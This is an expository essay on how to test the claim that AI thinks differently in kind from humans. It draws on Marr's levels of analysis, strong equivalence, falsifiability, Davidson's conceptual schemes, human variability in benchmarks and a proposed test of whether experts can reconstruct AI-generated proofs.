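# How to test whether AI thinks differently in kind from humans

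## What it means to say that AI thinks differently in kind

To say that AI thinks differently in kind from humans is to say that it solves problems in a different way, so that a person who became faster, remembered more or studied longer would still not be doing what the AI does. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, made this claim in September 2026 in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that the intelligence which large-scale training produces is "not directly comparable to human intelligence" and that it comes from a "fundamentally different process" (Pachocki, 2026).

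The systems he has in mind are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections that developers adjust through training. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of this training as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Reasoning models are trained further to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In mathematics, researchers can pair such a model with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof assistant can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that anyone understands why.

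Pachocki argues from how AI is made. He writes that it is "grown more than designed", and that developers repeat one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times to produce a system that works through abstract concepts, can simulate facets of human behaviour and cannot be fully described. He infers that nobody may assume such a system follows human principles, or generalises from them as a person would. This is a good reason for caution, which is the essay's main concern, and much of the essay argues for better monitoring and slower development. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that AI thinks differently in kind, because two systems with different histories can still work in the same way.

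The essay also names no observation that would show that the claim is false. A model that solved a problem in a recognisably human way would not obviously count against it, since Pachocki accepts that models can simulate human behaviour. Other writers make narrower versions of the claim, some of which are easier to test. All of them depend on what "in kind" means and on what is supposed to differ.

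### Degree and kind

The best-known use of the contrast between degree and kind concerns animals. In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He argued from intermediate cases. He thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet living species filled the wider gap with countless small steps.

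Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, replied that a deep functional break separates human minds from those of all other animals. They argued that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest and a doghouse look nothing alike.

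An experiment with baboons and people bears directly on machines, because the two species passed the same test by apparently different procedures. In 2001 Fagot and colleagues showed two baboons and two people arrays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The subjects then had to pick, from further arrays, the one that showed the same relation as the sample. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample from 16 icons to two, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

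Penn and colleagues explain the lopsided failure by supposing that the baboons judged the amount of variety in the array, measurable as entropy. Sixteen identical icons and two identical icons both have zero entropy, so a smaller array changes nothing on those trials. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits of entropy (the base-2 logarithm of 16), but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. The number of icons would not affect a solver that used the concept "different". Two animals are a small sample, but other experiments also found that baboons and pigeons do far better with 16 items than with two.

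Two replies to Penn and colleagues offer explanations for the apparent break between human and animal minds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals may simply lack the early experiences that prepare children for relational thought, and that supplying those experiences might bring more of it out. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent break to the extinction of the close relatives who would have filled the gap. Penn and colleagues themselves describe the break as a discontinuity in the *degree* to which humans and animals approximate a physical symbol system, meaning a system that handles symbols by rules that respect their structure. Since even these defenders of a break in kind describe it in terms of degree, the labels alone settle very little.

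Wasserman's reply suggests a usable criterion. A difference is one of degree if more speed, memory, time or training on the human side would remove it, and one of kind if they would not. For example, a calculator multiplies two twenty-digit numbers instantly, while a person with a pencil has to work through 400 single-digit products. That difference is large, but it is one of degree because the person can get the answer by a method taught in primary school.

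### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The computational level is what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses. The implementation level is the device's physical medium.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with sorting. Suppose two programs each put the names Dora, Ben, Carl, Ada in alphabetical order. One uses bubble sort, which goes through the list comparing each name with the next and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The first pass produces Ben, Carl, Ada, Dora. The second produces Ben, Ada, Carl, Dora, and the third completes the sort. The other program uses merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts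 the halves into Ben, Dora and Ada, Carl, and then merges them by repeatedly taking whichever front name comes earlier in the alphabet.

These programs are the same at the computational level, since both put any given list in the same order, but they differ at the algorithmic level. The medium is a separate matter, because a laptop or a person with index cards could carry out either procedure.

Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same finished list, but they differ in how long they take and in what they leave when interrupted. To sort 1,000 names, bubble sort needs up to 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. If stopped early, bubble sort leaves the names from the end of the alphabet in their final places, whereas merge sort leaves short sorted blocks. Marr made the same point about vision, writing that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed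 to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio used perceptual experiments to reject their own first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Their second account described the same computation with a different algorithm and fitted the experiments better.

Representations also belong to the algorithmic level. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Two solvers with the same goal may therefore find different problems easy if they use different representations.

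A difference in origin does not by itself show that AI thinks differently in kind from humans, as Marr's example of a supermarket cash register illustrates. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying when necessary, may be following the same algorithm as the register, even though the child learned it at school, engineers built it into the register, and the two are made of different materials.

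### Strong equivalence

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used these distinctions to set a standard for when two systems think alike. In *Computation and Cognition*, he treated the idea that the mind computes as a literal, testable hypothesis about people, so a model of the mind had to get the procedure right as well as the answers. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* explains his terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn called the functional architecture.

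Conversation alone can establish only the weak kind. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA fitted its users' sentences into ready-made templates and returned them as a therapist's questions. Some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person, though Weizenbaum had not tried to model how people understand language.

Centaur is a far more sophisticated case with the same weakness. Binz and colleagues made it by further training a language model on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks outside that training, it predicts people's behaviour better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fit people's choices when experimenters removed the task instructions or made them misleading. This suggests that it was not using the meaning of the instructions, which people have to rely on. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*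 (2026), Richardson, Varlet and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

They also think that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, so they consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for AI. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match between processes of trial and revision. One can accept their point without adopting their terms, because almost any machine will fail Pylyshyn's standard when compared with a human. Many pairs of humans will fail it too, since people learn different methods of subtraction.

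An AI thinks differently in kind only if it uses a procedure that people could not learn to use themselves, even with a reasonable amount of time and teaching. A failure of strong equivalence is not enough to show this. Bubble sort and merge sort are not strongly equivalent, but anyone who knows one can learn the other in an afternoon.

Whether language models think differently from humans depends on the level at which the two are compared. The difference in medium is obvious but tells us little about thinking. Behaviour can differ in some ways and match in others, even within a single model. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. People who can count don't have this problem. Yet the same model's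 probability judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same way that people's do. Language models also share the human tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is agreeable. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its mixed results are a reason not to draw a general conclusion from any one behaviour.

The serious disagreement is about the algorithmic level. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about what language models can teach linguists, splits the objection that what the models learn is "irreducibly alien" into questions about processing, learning and structure. One critic, Resnik, doubts that the models are useful accounts of human cognition at any of Marr's levels, yet he seems to allow that their behaviour may parallel people's. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) shows how two such judgments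 can be compatible. A description in terms of symbols and rules may be right about which problem a mind solves even if it is wrong about the procedure. On this view, a person and a network could both have mastered English grammar by different methods.

### Consciousness and capability

Whether an AI system thinks differently in kind from humans is a separate question from whether it is conscious, which concerns experience. Chandaria and colleagues treat intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle. Their illustrative estimates for consciousness in current language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theory of consciousness one favours and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this spread shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not a measured range. Researchers can study how a model solves problems without first settling whether it is conscious. Their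 findings may also inform the debate about consciousness, since some theories tie consciousness to the algorithm that a system runs.

Whether AI is more capable than people is a separate question. Pachocki observes that an AI need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous; it only has to surpass enough of them. This would be true even if the AI thought exactly as people do. Marr's cash register is better at addition than the child, though it perhaps uses the same algorithm. The baboons did worse than the people and apparently approached the task differently. Whether a system outperforms people is therefore poor evidence of whether it thinks differently from them.

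### What could count against the claim

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper admired the theory because it could have been refuted in this way. The claim that AI is an alien mind can't be tested like this until someone specifies at which level the difference lies and which result would rule it out.

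Even a claim that makes a risky prediction can be tested only together with other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls the resulting difficulty holist underdetermination. The prediction has the form "if T and A, then O", where T is the theory, A is the side assumptions and O is the predicted observation. If O fails to appear, T and A cannot both be true, but logic alone does not determine which to give up.

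When predictions failed, astronomers sometimes dropped a side assumption and sometimes the theory itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but nobody found an extra planet, and scientists eventually gave up Newton's theory. Scientists also need side assumptions to interpret what they observe. A nineteenth-century experiment compared the speed of light in air and in water to decide whether light consists of waves or particles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out, observers saw only a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one.

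The same is true of tests of AI. Suppose someone claims that a model found a proof by a way of thinking unavailable to people, and predicts that mathematicians will be unable to explain the proof. If they try and fail, the claim may be right. But the proof may have been too long for the time allowed, or specialists in the wrong field may have missed a familiar idea because of the formal notation. Researchers can check some of this with a control case, by giving the same mathematicians a proof of similar length and difficulty from a human or a conventional computer search, under the same conditions. If the mathematicians can't explain that proof either, the test has measured length or difficulty.

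*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers cannot use the usual evidence about human procedure, such as response times and people's reports of their own thinking, to choose between rival models of that procedure unless each kind of state in a model corresponds to a kind of state in the brain. If this is right, a comparison of human and machine behaviour also needs evidence about the internal workings of both. Developers can read and alter every number in a neural network, but nobody can do the same with a human brain, so the human half of the comparison may be harder to establish.

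## How to state the claim so that evidence could refute it

Before testing whether AI thinks differently in kind, a researcher has to decide which version of the claim to test, which people to compare the AI with, and which results would count against the claim. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can make almost any outcome fit the claim.

### Four versions of the claim

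Writers who call AI alien make at least four different claims, and an observation that refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

| Version | What it says | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile claim | AI has a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. | Some people turn out to have much the same mix. |
| Discovery claim | AI reaches ideas that people were unlikely to find but can understand. | People without AI reach the same ideas just as readily. |
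| Procedure claim | AI solves problems by different procedures from people. | AI and people turn out to follow the same steps. |
| Concept claim | AI uses concepts that people cannot have. | People learn the supposedly unavailable concept and apply it correctly to new cases. |

The profile claim is the easiest to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They propose giving an AI system and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Suppose a system beat 99% of people at memory but only 20% at social cognition. The profile claim would fail if some people in the sample also ranked that much higher at memory than at social cognition.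 If nobody did, the claim would survive, but this would not show a difference in kind, because the method measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack, but their method would not detect them.

An earlier human solution would refute the claim that an AI discovered how to solve a problem. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes an AI system that worked through 700 open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians confirmed. The researchers who ran it warned that the model might have absorbed a solution from existing papers, and they searched its written reasoning for signs of this. Even a completely new solution may reflect only a difference in degree, since mathematicians who can understand it might have found it with more time.

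*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares people with 42 open models on 433 questions about everyday reasoning, offers some evidence against the procedure claim. In the study's reference condition, people's accuracy was about five percentage points higher when a model's preference between the answers was one standard deviation stronger. The relationship hardly changed when the analysis accounted for how common the wording was. The same questions thus tend to be easy for people and models, but this is only modest evidence that they follow the same steps, because some questions may be easy by any method. Even if the steps differ, the difference is one of kind only if people could not learn the AI's procedure.

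Researchers can test the claim that AI has concepts humans cannot learn, but only one candidate at a time. They might find a distinction inside a network that matches no human concept (some writers call this a xeno-representation) and then try to teach it to people. If people learned it, that would refute the claim for that distinction only, and a failed attempt would not show that nobody could ever learn it.

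Pachocki does not say which of these claims he is making. He describes AI as overtaking people on more and more axes, which is a profile claim, and his phrase "fundamentally different process" suggests the procedure claim. His remark that nobody can fully describe such a system sounds like the concept claim, but he says the same of neuroscience, so the lack of a complete description would not show that AI thinks differently in kind from humans.

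### Could an AI have concepts that people cannot?

Some philosophers argue that the concept claim makes no sense. Davidson (1973), in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, attacked the idea that two groups could organise experience by systems of categories with nothing in common. His argument against a wholly different system, or scheme, runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and two languages express the same scheme if people can translate each into the other.
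2. A wholly different scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.
3. We have no understanding of truth in a language that is independent of translation.
4. We therefore cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.

The link between schemes and languages holds for what an AI writes, but perhaps not for what happens inside it. Language models write in human languages, so people can read most of what they produce. But the models compute with long lists of numbers, which may encode distinctions that never appear in their writing.

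The link between truth and translation is also open to doubt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may work by finding features too complex for people to understand. Biologists can compare a predicted shape with a measured one without translating those features. Accurate predictions are some reason to think that the features track something real. A defender of Davidson could answer that only the prediction is true or false, and that people understand the prediction.

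The concept claim does not require a wholly different scheme, since an AI could share most of our concepts and have a few that we lack. Davidson also rejected such partial differences, because when translation fails at one point we cannot tell whether the other speaker has a different concept or merely a different belief. His reasoning, as Lepore (1998) explains in *Conceptual schemes*, is that what causes a belief helps determine what it is about, so an interpreter has to assume that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own.

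If a neural network groups together cases that people keep apart, it may have found a useful distinction or made a mistake. Researchers can check whether the grouping helps the network predict new cases correctly. If they still cannot tell which it is, that does not show that there is no difference.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected more generally that arguments like Davidson's make what exists depend on what people can conceive, which is a form of idealism. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel rejected the thesis that if something exists, someone with mental capacities roughly like ours could conceive that it exists. He asked readers to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine for life. Much exists that they could never conceive of, and more capable beings might say the same about us.

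Another argument against the concept claim comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine, following simple rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, could carry out any computation that any other such machine could. He modelled the machine on a human clerk with pencil and paper, so a person with enough paper and time could follow every step of a language model's computation. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. If he is right, the concept claim is false.

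Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic steps to produce one token, so a person doing one step a second without a break would need more than 4,000 years. This alone does not defeat the argument, because time is a difference of degree. A better objection is that a person could carry out the steps without understanding them.

John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, illustrates the difference. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols. Searle aimed the example at the claim that computers understand language, but a person working through a model's arithmetic is in the same position as the man. Gilestro replies that no single region of the brain understands language either, although the whole person does. By analogy, the man, the rules and the paper might together understand Chinese.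 But the man himself still would not, so this reply does not help the universality argument. Deutsch's claim is about explanation, which goes beyond carrying out steps. Turing's proof does not cover explanation, and nobody has proved a matching theorem that does.

Other philosophers argue that human understanding has limits. Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that thing. A monkey's mind is closed to electrons, and McGinn thinks ours is closed to how the brain produces consciousness. Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky sees no reason to exempt humans from such limits, since they are biological organisms too.

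McGinn and Chomsky make it plausible that people cannot understand some things, but they offer no reliable way to tell a permanent limit from a temporary one. Nagel (1998) described his view as close to McGinn's but without the pessimism. He took our failure to understand how mind and brain are related as a sign that our present concepts are inadequate, which leaves room for better ones. A limit on human understanding also would not show that an AI had passed it, since an AI that learned mainly from human writing might share many of our limits.

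These arguments leave the concept claim possible but unproven. No experiment can show that no human will ever grasp a particular concept. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to name the concept, the people who will try to learn it and how much teaching they will get, and then predict that they will fail.

### Which people to compare AI with

People differ from one another, so a machine can be far from the average person and still be within the human range. Comparing AI only with the average can therefore mislead. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) rejects the idea of a standard or average human capability because people have very different profiles.

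*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments on common-sense judgment from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments had no correct answer; participants might judge, for example, how much each of several people is to blame for an accident. The researchers measured the squared correlation between the average answers of models and of people, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for no relationship. The best model scored 0.59 on the text experiments. When the researchers split the human participants at random into two groups, the squared correlation between the groups' averages was 0.93, after a correction for group size.

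Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to check that converting them to a new format had not distorted them. The new averages matched the original ones with a score of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62. The gap is therefore probably real, at least for models released up to April 2026.

But the human scores compare one group average with another, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. Suppose two groups of 50 people take part in an experiment, and each person's answers vary independently around a shared pattern. If the two group averages have a squared correlation of 0.93, a typical person's answers would have a squared correlation of only about 0.34 with a group's average. A model that scored 0.59 would be closer to the average than a typical participant would be. The gap between 0.59 and 0.93 therefore shows that the best model does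 not reproduce the average human answer, but not that it falls outside human variation.

A fairer test would measure each person's distance from everyone else the same way it measures the AI's. With 200 people, a researcher could compare each one with the average of the other 199 and count how many are at least as far away as the AI. If ten are, the AI is unusual but within the human range. The researcher should also look at combinations of results. A system might remember text better than most people and count worse than most, with each result inside the human range, even if no one person does both.

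The size of a difference between models and people means little unless we know how much people differ from one another. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models written versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the subject sees a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. The models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters and people for 7%, although the earlier letters stayed visible to the models. This gap of 26 percentage points would be very large if people's error rates typically varied by 5 points, but if they varied by 25, many people would make as many errors as the models. In one analysis, Hou and colleagues therefore divided each model's distance from the human average by the standard deviation among people.

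Researchers also have to decide which people define the human range. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* treats the whole world population as the ideal reference, but warns that such a sample would include babies and people with cognitive decline, making it easier for AI to reach the "human level". For a claim about a difference in kind, the wider range is safer, because if even a few people solve a problem the way an AI does, humans can think that way. For research mathematics, however, the comparison has to be with specialists, because most people wouldn't understand proofs written by humans either.

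Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to responses from a population of people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model gave very consistent answers even at a setting that researchers often assume will produce human-like variety. Variation between runs was noise around a single judgment, whereas variation between people reflected different interpretations. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) describes a test in which models rated how likely various conclusions were. In one set-up, 30 answers to the same question contained, on average, only one distinct score. Telling the models to adopt different personalities did not produce human-like variety.

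Pooling different models does not solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words beginning with a given letter, and none reproduced the full range of human behaviour, alone or combined.

Some researchers treat the lack of variety in a model's answers as a difference between human and machine thinking. Comparing one model with many people is unfair, because one person who answered the same question 30 times with no memory of earlier answers might be just as consistent. Researchers can learn a lot about one model by running it a thousand times, but little about AI in general. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that researchers may overstate how far models resemble people if they ignore individual differences. Ignoring those differences may also lead them to overstate how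 far models differ from people.

### How much a result should count

A result can fit a claim well and still be poor evidence for it. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that experts try to explain an AI-generated proof and fail. Many proofs are hard to explain for other reasons, so let the probability of failure be 0.9 if the AI thinks differently in kind and 0.6 if it does not, as an illustration. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, and the odds of the claim should be multiplied by this ratio. Someone who starts with a 20% belief in the claim has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or a belief of about 27%. Although failure is likely if the claim is true, it should change anyone's belief only slightly.

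A control case can make the same result far more informative. Suppose the experts first explain comparable human proofs. If the AI does not think differently in kind, they should have little trouble explaining its proof too, so the probability that they fail might drop from 0.6 to 0.1. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
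|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control case, experts fail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| No control case, experts succeed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Control case, experts fail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| Control case, experts succeed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3% |

Repeating a weak test is not a reliable substitute for a better one, because the results may not be independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a belief from 20% to about 94%. But if the same experts fail on ten proofs from the same model because the proofs are all too long, the later failures add almost no evidence.

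The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives similar advice without assigning probabilities to claims. She holds that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. With the numbers above, a false claim would fail the test without a control case only 40% of the time, so that test is not severe. Adding a control case raises the figure to 90%.

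Choosing the criterion after seeing the results makes a test less severe. If a researcher compares AI with people on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck alone, the chance that at least one will show a difference is 64%. A researcher who reports only that measure has run a test that was likely to find a difference even if none existed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the key measure for each task after seeing initial results. Many of the differences they found are too large for luck to be a likely explanation, but a repeat with the same measures, fixed in advance, would be a more severe test.

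Before the test, a researcher should write down which AI system and which people will take part, how long they will have, which control cases they will face and what score will count against the claim. They should also say which results would be inconclusive, such as a failure to explain the control proofs too.

### What each side would have to predict

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, argues that sceptics about AI keep changing their criteria. They define genuine intelligence so that a machine could never have it, then dismiss whatever the machine does as imitation. He calls this the mimicry trap. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poetry in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and confirmed that she had written the poems, yet Thomas Jefferson later dismissed them as beneath criticism. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form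 of the arguments, not their moral stakes.

Gilestro sees the same pattern in the history of AI. Critics thought chess required intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then they called it calculation. They did much the same with Go, professional exams and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. He therefore asks critics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

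That demand is reasonable, but a change of criteria is sometimes justified. People who thought chess required general intelligence learned from chess computers that it did not. In a 2024 *Science* article quoted in *What I Read* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expected the Turing test to become another casualty of "our shifting conceptions of intelligence", because fluent language may not prove general intelligence. A new criterion is legitimate if critics have a reason for it other than wanting to exclude machines, and if they also apply it to people.

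Gilestro is mainly defending the view that AI is intelligent, which is compatible with its thinking differently in kind. He treats it as a warning sign when critics object to how a system works rather than to what it does, but the procedure claim is entirely about how a system works. He explains that early models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they received words in chunks rather than as individual letters. He is right that this does not show a lack of intelligence, but it is a difference in how models and people represent words.

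To test his position, Gilestro would have to predict that AI's success carries over to new problems, which he accepts researchers should test. If a model has more than an imitation of an ability, rewording a problem or changing its details should not lower the model's performance much more than it lowers people's. Anyone who goes further and concludes that AI thinks as people do would have to name a difference that would count against this. Otherwise, they could explain away every odd error as a quirk of the machine's design, just as the critics explain away every success.

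Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take nearly the opposite view. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find a gap between people and language models at each. In their account, people start from perception and social life, interpret whole situations, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and care about the outcome. Language models only continue text in statistically likely ways. When the researchers reach causal reasoning, they call the divergence "irreconcilable".

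The two sides disagree sharply about an earlier experiment by Quattrociocchi and others. Gilestro reports that six language models and a group of non-experts judged whether news sites were reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates such sites, on 85% to 97% of the unreliable ones, while the people did no better than chance. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors warned that the models were producing an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro regards this as a clear case of the mimicry trap, because the models succeeded and the people failed.

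More accurate answers could not settle this dispute, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the condition they describe persists even when a model's answers are correct. They also describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible words. Millière and Buckner warn against arguments of this kind. This description fits any system that produces text one token at a time, whatever happens inside it, so it cannot show that the system does not reason.

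The fault-lines argument does suggest some predictions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend testing whether models withhold judgment when they should, and whether they rely on causes when familiar correlations break down. To make their view refutable, they would have to predict that models will fail these tests and keep failing as they get larger.

Some evidence already counts against the most absolute version of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view, that models lack any ability to monitor their own uncertainty. Hou and colleagues measured how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation. The models' stated confidence scored 0.57 and people's scored 0.71. But the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did. The models apparently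 had some information about their own reliability that their stated confidence did not reflect well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could deny that this is real self-monitoring, but they would then have to say what would count as self-monitoring.

Their claim that models lack an intuitive understanding of minds faces a similar problem. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a standard test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person would now expect popcorn. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what transparency implied, which suggests that the models had often missed that the person could see the popcorn, rather than failed to understand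 beliefs. If a sentence of explanation can remove a difference between models and humans, it is not a difference in kind.

Millière and Buckner object to the phrase "alien intelligence". They say that people who use it generously judge a model's behaviour to be obviously intelligent, while denying that the processes behind it are like ours. In their view, the label mostly avoids the question, because good answers do not reveal the process behind them. A student who has memorised the answer key can score as well as one who understands the subject. Millière and Buckner see more use for the phrase in sciences such as biology, where researchers can at least judge a system by how well it predicts nature, than in language, where it is much less clear what would count as success.

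Millière and Buckner do not rule out a deep difference between models and people. Their position implies that anyone who claims one must show that the model did not memorise its answers, identify the mechanism that produced them, and show that people do not use the same mechanism. Researchers can look for the mechanism by altering part of the network and seeing how its behaviour changes. Someone who believes in alien intelligence should therefore predict that researchers will find a general problem-solving method that human subjects do not use, while someone who thinks the label is empty should predict that they will find memorised answers or a familiar method. Millière and Buckner observe that as language models become more capable, their patterns of error on many reasoning tasks tend to become more like those of humans, whereas we would expect them to become less so if greater capability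 made AI more alien.

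## Results that experts can verify but cannot reconstruct

The reconstruction test treats experts' failure to explain an AI system's correct result as evidence that the system thinks differently in kind from humans. Suppose a system writes a proof, a proof assistant confirms every step, and the best mathematicians in the field still cannot explain why the proof works. Their failure might reveal something about the process behind the proof that its correctness alone does not. Mathematics suits this test because a proof can be correct whether or not anyone understands it.

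Factoring a number shows the difference between verifying a result and reconstructing it. Anyone can verify that 8051 = 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Finding the factors takes longer. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order, starting from 2, reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both methods give the same answer, so verifying it doesn't reveal which one was used. A person who has reconstructed the second method can also factor 8091, which is 90² − 3², and can explain that the trick fails for 8053 because 8100 − 8053 is 47, which is not a square.

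### How to run the test

A fair test would go as follows:

1. Choose the result before anyone has tried to explain it. A researcher who picks a proof because experts have already given up on it will naturally find that experts fail.
2. Verify the result independently, preferably with a proof assistant, and check that the formal statement matches the theorem that mathematicians care about.
3. Name the experts, the hours they will spend and the help they may use, such as textbooks, questions to the AI, or lessons of the kind that researchers have tried in chess.
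4. Ask the experts to explain the argument, adapt it to a variant of the theorem, predict which step fails if someone drops an assumption, and find an error that the researcher has planted.
5. Give them control cases of similar length and difficulty under the same conditions. Some should come from people and some from conventional computer searches.
6. Repeat the test with much more time and help.

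People easily overestimate how well they understand a proof, so an expert's explanation is not enough to show understanding. The other tasks have answers that a researcher can check. For example, the researcher can find out which steps depend on an assumption by deleting the assumption from the formal proof and seeing where the proof assistant reports an error. The experts must work without the proof assistant, because it would show them these steps and find the planted error at once.

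Scores on these tasks mean little without controls, because good mathematicians miss errors in human proofs too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains his argument. Kempe imagined the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Some country on it must have five neighbours or fewer. Without that country, four colours are enough for the rest, and Kempe argued that one can always swap colours until the missing country fits back in. Percy Heawood noticed eleven years later that the swapping can fail when the country has five neighbours. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, announced in 1993, also had a serious flaw. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer found it only after newspapers around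 the world had celebrated the proof, and that Wiles needed another year to repair it.

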